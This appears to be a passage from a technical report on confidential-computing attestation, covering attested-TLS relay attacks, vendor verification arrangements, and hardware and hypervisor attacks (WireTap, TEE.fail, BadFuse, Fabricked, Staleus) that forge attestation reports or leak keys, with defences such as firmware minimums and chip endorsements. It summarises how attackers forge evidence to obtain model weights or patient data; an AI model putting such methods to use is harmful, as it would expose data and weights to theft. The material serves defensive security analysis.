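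The method depends on the software in the TEE. The draft requires that only signed code be able to request a report. Otherwise an attacker could ask the genuine machine for a report containing the binding value from the attacker's own session with the client. The software must also generate the authentication key inside the TEE, and the report must contain a hash of that key's public half.

Attesting later creates a new risk that an application could send data before the check is complete. According to notes of a meeting on the IETF's *SEAT* work, Paul Wouters said it is difficult to formally prove that an application will wait. Version 03 prohibits application data until attestation is complete. It also bans session resumption and early data, two TLS shortcuts that could let data through before the new check.

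Version 03 uses the label "Attestation" in the formula but "Attestation Binding" in an earlier passage, so two programs that followed different passages would calculate different values and reject each other's valid reports. The researchers had not finished their formal analysis of the method, so there is less evidence that it is secure than that the designs it would replace are insecure.

Version 04 came out on 19 September 2026, and a new version of a competing draft for attestation during the handshake followed a day later. According to IETF's *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)* page, the working group had adopted neither by then. Its only adopted draft covered security goals and use cases. Some developers have moved to post-handshake attestation without waiting for adoption, including Privasys, which switched two of its libraries on 4 September.

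Other repairs need fewer changes to TLS software. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents TLSLatch, which attests that the server's temporary key-exchange value came from inside the protected VM. TLSLatch holds back outgoing traffic until verification succeeds, and existing applications and certificates need no changes.

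Another approach resembles the key release for weights. Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, recommends attesting each machine before any session starts, giving a shared secret only to machines that pass, and using the secret to set up the connection. Van Lare works for Anjuna, which sells a product built this way, and says the method makes diversion impossible because an impostor cannot pass attestation. However, the attacker in Sardar, Moustafa and Aura's work uses a compromised machine that runs the approved software in a TEE. If that machine can still produce a valid report, it will receive the secret too.

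### Who signs and who verifies in practice

These arrangements can differ even within a single product. Cohere's *Remote Attestation* describes a customer-side proxy for Model Vault that follows different procedures for AMD and Intel machines.

On AMD machines, the proxy sends a new nonce each time it fetches the server's encryption key. It checks the processor's evidence itself, using AMD's certificates, and asks NVIDIA to check the GPU. It then compares the results with a policy from Cohere's public repository, after checking that the repository's release workflow signed the policy.

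On Intel machines, Intel's Trust Authority checks the evidence against a policy registered with it and issues a token valid for a few minutes. The proxy checks Intel's signature on the token. The customer therefore relies on Intel's nonce for freshness, not on one of its own.

In both cases, the proxy encrypts each request to a public key that the VM includes in its evidence. A load balancer can forward the request but cannot read it. An attacker gains nothing by relaying the evidence through another machine unless that machine also has the private key.

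| Deployment | Who publishes the expected measurements | Who verifies the machine | What outsiders can examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tinfoil | Tinfoil, through a GitHub workflow that signs with Sigstore | The customer's client checks the router, and the router checks the model servers | Source code of the security-critical parts, releases and log entries |
| Cohere on AMD | Cohere, through a signed release workflow | The customer's proxy, with NVIDIA checking the GPU | Policies and log entries, plus source code that Cohere describes as open and reproducible |
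| Cohere on Intel | Cohere, which also registers the policy with Intel | Intel, with NVIDIA checking the GPU | The same policies and source code, plus the policy's name and hash in each token |
| NVIDIA's model for customer-hosted AI | The model provider defines them, and the key-release authority holds them | The key-release authority | Whatever the parties agree on, such as an audit or a source review |

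Cohere argues that customers do not have to take its word for what is running. That is true for a customer who has the software rebuilt and compares the measurements, but a customer who installs every update without review is still trusting Cohere, which also supplies the proxy and publishes the policies. For its own service, Intel also offers a proof from SGX enclaves that the programs behind a token ran unmodified. This protects customers against a dishonest operator of the service, but they still have to trust Intel's chips.

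In all four arrangements, the company that supplies the server software also decides which measurements are acceptable. An independent review of that software also has to cover the connection protocol. The security company Trail of Bits reviewed Meta's system extensively but, according to Sardar's talk *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, did not find the relay attack.

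## When the hardware evidence itself is forged

Every check so far assumes that only genuine hardware can sign an attestation report. An attacker who steals a chip's signing key can write a report with any contents, including the launch digest of the approved image, the developer's ID_KEY_DIGEST and a high security version number, none of which is secret.

The hospital's verifier would then build the same claims set as for the real VM, including an entry under the developer's ID key, although no processor had checked an ID block. Every condition on the authority arrays would succeed, yet the software that receives the patient records might be running on an ordinary computer with no protection.

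Tying the report to the connection does not help, because the attacker can put its own public key and the client's nonce in the report. One forged report is enough for the AI developer to lose control of the weights permanently.

A genuine report can also mislead, because the approved image may have started exactly as the report describes but on a machine whose broken isolation lets the host read or change the VM's memory. Checking who signed the image reveals neither a forged report nor broken isolation. If the chip's maker has published a fix for the isolation, the verifier can require it.

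### Attacks that need physical access

A server TEE encrypts data before it leaves the processor for the memory chips. On current servers this encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. Someone who can watch the traffic can recognize repeated values and sometimes work out a secret key from the pattern. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that Intel's older SGX design for personal computers gave stronger protection. Intel gave that up on servers to raise the amount of encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte.

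Watching memory traffic requires an interposer, a device that fits between a memory module and its slot. Earlier research put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000, which made the threat seem unlikely. In 2025, an attack called WireTap cut that to about $1,000 (The Hacker News, 2025). WireTap worked on Intel SGX servers with DDR4 memory, and the researchers extracted a machine's attestation key within 45 minutes, according to SecurityWeek. Another team's attack, Battering RAM, needed less than $50 of equipment and affected both SGX and AMD's SEV.

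TEE.fail extended WireTap to newer servers with DDR5 memory, again for under $1,000. Chuang and colleagues extracted a key from an Intel machine with the status "UpToDate", meaning it had no missing security updates. This key certifies the keys that sign SGX and TDX reports, so they could forge both on any computer. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by a developer at the blockchain company Ritual, describes a forged TDX report with nonsensical measurements that still passed verification at Intel's highest trust level.

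The forged Intel reports also undermined NVIDIA's GPU attestation. Chuang and colleagues presented a genuine GPU attestation from another computer as their own and passed NVIDIA's check while running a language model chat program without TEE protection. This worked without breaking the GPU because the measured code that should have tied the GPU to the VM was not running in a TEE.

On AMD's Zen 5 processors, the researchers extracted a signing key that a program was using inside a confidential VM, but not the chip's attestation key, so they leaked a secret from a genuine VM rather than forging a report. Such a leak could still be serious for the hospital, since a server's TLS key is also a secret in the VM's memory. *TEE Anchor* notes that on Intel processors, the attestation keys themselves pass through main memory, where an interposer can reach them.

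Researchers used both kinds of failure to obtain the master key of Secret Network, the blockchain that had switched from signer sealing to hash sealing. With WireTap, they joined its test network using a forged report and received the master key from the other nodes. With TEE.fail, they read a node's private key directly out of the approved enclave and used it to get the master key without forging anything. Pinning the exact code hash could not prevent this.

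### Attacks through the host's software

Unlike physical attacks, which need somebody at the machine, several attacks from 2026 need only control of the host's software. The cloud company has that control by definition, and an intruder might gain it.

*Overview of Interconnect Corruption Attacks (XCA)* traces some of these attacks to a conflict in AMD's design. The security processor relies on the Infinity Fabric, the internal network that carries data between parts of the processor, to deliver its writes to memory. But the host's startup firmware and hypervisor help configure that network, even though SEV-SNP treats both as untrusted.

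*FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) demonstrates an attack by someone who controls the hypervisor and the startup firmware. The attacker interferes with the security processor's setup of the table that protects VM memory, and can then read and write the victim VM's memory, turn on debugging and forge attestation reports. The attacker does not need to steal the chip's key, because a real chip signs the false contents.

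AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* confirms the flaw on some Zen 5 products and rates its severity at 5.9 out of 10. The score reflects a loss of integrity but no loss of confidentiality, although Schlüter and colleagues report that they could read the victim's memory. The hospital should treat the flaw as a threat to its records regardless of the score.

The Staleus attack needs only a malicious hypervisor. In *STALEUS*, Schlüter and Shinde (2026) made the security processor and the main processor cores read different versions of the same memory. They used the difference to enable debugging in a VM that had passed attestation, insert their own code and bias the Linux random number generator. The attack worked every time on the Zen 4 and Zen 5 processors they tested. A VM with a biased generator might create predictable TLS keys, which would also expose it to the relay attacks on attested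 TLS.

An attacker can also forge attestation reports with software alone. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) extracted the secret from which the EPYC Milan, a first-generation SEV-SNP chip, derives its report-signing keys. They call the final stage of the attack BadFuse. The attacker needs control of the host and the ability to replace firmware in its flash memory, but does not have to open the server.

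| Attack | Access needed | Hardware affected | Result | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Physical | Intel SGX servers with DDR4 memory | Forged SGX reports | None planned |
| TEE.fail | Physical, plus control of the operating system | Intel SGX and TDX servers with DDR5 memory; AMD Zen 5 | Forged Intel reports; a key taken from an AMD VM | None planned |
| BadFuse | Host software and firmware | AMD EPYC Milan | Forged reports for any firmware version | None; AMD's reply was that no action is necessary |
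| Fabricked | Hypervisor and startup firmware | Some AMD Zen 5 products | Access to VM memory and false reports | Updates released or planned |
| Staleus | Hypervisor | AMD Zen 4 and Zen 5 | Access to the memory of an attested VM | Covered in AMD's Security Bulletin 3039 |

SentinelOne's *CVE-2025-54509* identifies that bulletin as AMD's advisory for the flaw behind Staleus. More attacks have followed. In September 2026, The Hacker News (2026) reported that one, DDRop, breaks both Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP.

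### Whether physical attacks should count

Intel and AMD both consider interposer attacks outside the scope of their products' protections. Intel (2025) states that its memory encryption gives limited confidentiality and no protection against tampering or replay when the attacker has physical access. It notes that it said this in 2021, and it did not plan to issue a vulnerability number for WireTap or Battering RAM. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) maintains this position.

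Intel suggests using an integrity mode, available on its newer server processors, as extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM. It does not suggest it as a remedy for WireTap or TEE.fail, which only record traffic. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel believes no microcode update can change the encryption engine in existing chips, so they expect interposers to remain a threat for the foreseeable future.

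AMD likewise plans no mitigation for TEE.fail, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). It takes the same position on a related attack in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*. But AMD did release fixes in December 2025, as an additional layer of defense, for a flaw that requires physical access to exploit, according to its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*.

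The researchers reply that many customers use TEEs because they do not want to trust the operator. Chuang and colleagues note that vendors designed server TEEs for data centers whose operators provide physical security, while some blockchain networks let anyone join from anywhere with a valid report. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, calls physical access "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". Flashbots adds that a report contains no evidence of the processor's location, so an operator could produce a valid one from a server in a basement.

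The vendors disclosed the limit, and it is reasonable for a customer who trusts the cloud company to guard its buildings. If the software flaws are fixed, the hospital can use a TEE to protect its records from remote administrators and intruders, but it still has to trust the cloud company.

Model owners have a worse problem when customers host the model themselves, as with Google's Gemini on customers' own NVIDIA machines. The customer, who might want to copy the weights, then controls physical access to the machine. If the machine had an affected Intel processor, a customer with an interposer and some skill might be able to forge the report that releases the key.

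### Requiring current firmware

Requiring minimum firmware versions is the main defense against broken isolation. The chip maker assigns these version numbers, which are different from the security version number that a developer puts in an ID block. AMD keeps separate numbers for the security processor's boot loader, the SEV firmware and the main processor's microcode.

A verifier needs a reason to believe the numbers, since an attacker who has taken over old firmware could try to report a newer version. AMD's answer is to give each version a different signing key. Within each layer, the chip derives a series of seeds by repeated hashing:

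seed(v − 1) = Hash(seed(v))

The chip gives its software only the seed for the version it is running. Software at version 5 can hash its seed to get the one for version 4, but it would have to reverse the hash to get the seed for version 6. AMD certifies a separate signing key for each chip and combination of versions. An attacker who breaks version 5 can therefore sign reports for version 5 and earlier, but not for the repaired version 6.

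This makes a minimum version a strong check as long as the root seed stays secret. In *StackWarp*, Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues (2026) used a flaw of the same name to break the integrity of SEV-SNP VMs. The fix includes new microcode. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* lists the values that verifiers should look for, including hexadecimal minimums of 51 and 4E for Turin-generation chips. The verifier can reject any report with a lower microcode number.

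Some fixes appear elsewhere in the attestation report. For the physical firmware flaw that AMD chose to repair, the verifier must check bit 5 of the platform info field. If the signing key stays the same, a bit like this is weaker evidence than a new version number because compromised firmware could set it. A policy written before the fix also wouldn't check the bit, so somebody has to read each advisory and update the policy.

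Fixes can take months to reach customers. On 12 August 2026, AMD listed firmware for an attack called Mior and microcode for another called Skyfall, but it planned to give server makers the full platform firmware only in December for Mior and November for Skyfall. In the meantime, a hospital has to either accept a known risk or insist on such a fix, which may leave it with few machines to choose from.

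Requiring a minimum version does not stop TEE.fail, because the Intel machine was already up to date. It also fails on Milan, where Shen and Qin obtained the root seed and could derive the signing key for any version, including those AMD has not released.

AMD told Shen and Qin that no action was necessary because the attack depends on an earlier flaw that AMD had already disclosed. But that flaw is in code that AMD cannot change after manufacture, and Shen and Qin found that an attacker can still load the old firmware. AMD had relied on versioned keys to expose machines running old firmware, and BadFuse defeats that protection. A hospital that does not trust its host's administrators should reject Milan chips, whatever firmware version they report.

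A relying party that requires a minimum firmware version trusts the chip maker to find flaws, disclose them promptly and record the fixes in a way that old firmware cannot imitate.

### Evidence of who holds the machine

A forged report remains tied to the chip whose key the attacker stole, because the chip maker's certificate links that key to the chip's identifier. *TEE Anchor* makes use of this link:

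1. An organization, such as a cloud company, reads the identifier of each of its chips from evidence that the chip maker has signed.
2. It issues a certificate for each identifier under its own root key.
3. The verifier checks the attestation report in the usual way.
4. It then checks that the chip's identifier also appears in a valid certificate from the organization.

An attacker who breaks open a server at home can forge a report, but has no certificate for that chip. The organization can also revoke a certificate when it sells a server or suspects an attack, without waiting for the chip maker. The prototype handles Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP and Arm's equivalent, although the Arm test used an emulator because no production hardware was available. The additional check took about 5 milliseconds on the Intel machines.

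Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements work similarly for SGX and TDX. The hospital's policy could then require an entry under the cloud company's key as well as one under the developer's. A factory reset gives the machine a new identifier and invalidates its old endorsements, so an honest owner can recover from a suspected key theft.

On AMD machines, a provider can sign reports with a key that AMD issues only to registered cloud companies. However, the chip's key protects the provider's key during delivery, so Shen and Qin conclude that the provider's key is no safer than the chip's. On Milan, this defense could fail along with the others.

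Cloud providers differ in whether they vouch that a machine runs in their cloud. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, Amazon signs every Nitro attestation, and Azure supplies a certificate chain showing that a VM runs in its cloud. Google had no equivalent for ordinary TDX and SEV-SNP machines, though work on one was reportedly underway. The post reports that a home machine running Google's published firmware could produce a TDX attestation that looked just like one from Google's data center. Google's signature on the firmware measurement, like a developer's signature on an image, identifies the code but not where it runs.

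*Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes another method, which ties the TEE to a separate security chip, or a virtual version of one, that the cloud company has certified. *TEE Anchor* objects that this gives attackers a new component to target, and that getting evidence from that component takes about 300 to 550 milliseconds.

With any of these methods, the hospital trusts the cloud company to guard its machines and to certify only machines it controls. *TEE Anchor* explicitly excludes attackers with physical access to the organization's machines from its threat model. If an insider extracted a key from one certified server, reports forged with that key would pass the check from anywhere until the company revoked the certificate. When the customer who owns the server is the suspected thief, the customer's endorsement gives the model owner no assurance.

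### Allow-lists and physical security

A relying party can be stricter and accept reports only from a list of particular chips. An attacker then has to get a key from one of those machines, whereas one broken Intel server anywhere can produce reports that satisfy every verifier that doesn't keep such a list. A list suits a hospital that rents the same dozen servers for a year, but not a large service that moves work among thousands of machines and replaces them often.

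Someone still has to verify where each chip is. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of independent organizations, keeps a shared registry that links chips to physical locations. Adding a machine requires a majority vote and evidence such as a visit by members. According to the Ritual developer's post, only the method based on human witnesses was operating, and checking each processor in person does not scale. Relying parties have to trust the witnesses and trust that nobody has moved or opened the machine since their visit.

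Secret Network combined these approaches after the attacks. A node on Azure can join automatically because Microsoft's certificate identifies its host. Any other node must be on a list or be voted in by the network.

Both methods depend on good physical security. The Ritual developer describes armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of access control at Google's data centers, which would stop nearly any outsider. But an insider may need only about 15 minutes to carry out TEE.fail, according to the same post, or three, according to an article that Schneier quotes. An attestation report doesn't show any of these precautions, so the hospital has to rely on audits, contracts and the company's reputation.

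Guards also do not protect against an order from the company's own management or from a government. The Ritual developer argues that a government could secretly compel a cloud operator to capture data, and speculates that it could also obtain signing keys from a chip maker. The post gives no evidence that this has happened. A hospital worried about a particular government should consider which country's laws apply to the cloud company and the chip maker, as well as where the server is.

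### Evidence from more than one vendor

How much it helps to ask for evidence from two vendors depends on what the hospital wants to protect. If the aim is a correct result, several machines with chips from different vendors can do the same work and compare their outputs. This works for reproducible builds, format conversion and reproducible quantization.

Adding vendors makes patient records harder to keep secret. If the hospital sends the records to both an Intel machine and an AMD machine, an attacker needs to break only one of them to read the records. The hospital can avoid this by splitting the data so that no machine has all of it, but computing on split data adds delay and network traffic.

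Combined evidence from a processor and a GPU can also look more independent than it is. Chuang and colleagues passed Intel's and NVIDIA's checks with a stolen Intel key and a borrowed GPU report. Evidence from two vendors counts as two separate obstacles only if each piece attests to its connection to the other and an attacker can't forge both attestations with one key.

Stolen hardware keys also cast doubt on old records, because someone who extracts a key today could sign a false record of a training run or build that supposedly took place last year. As with stolen signing keys, the remedy is an independent timestamp. A developer can get one by putting each hardware-signed record in a transparency log when the work is done.
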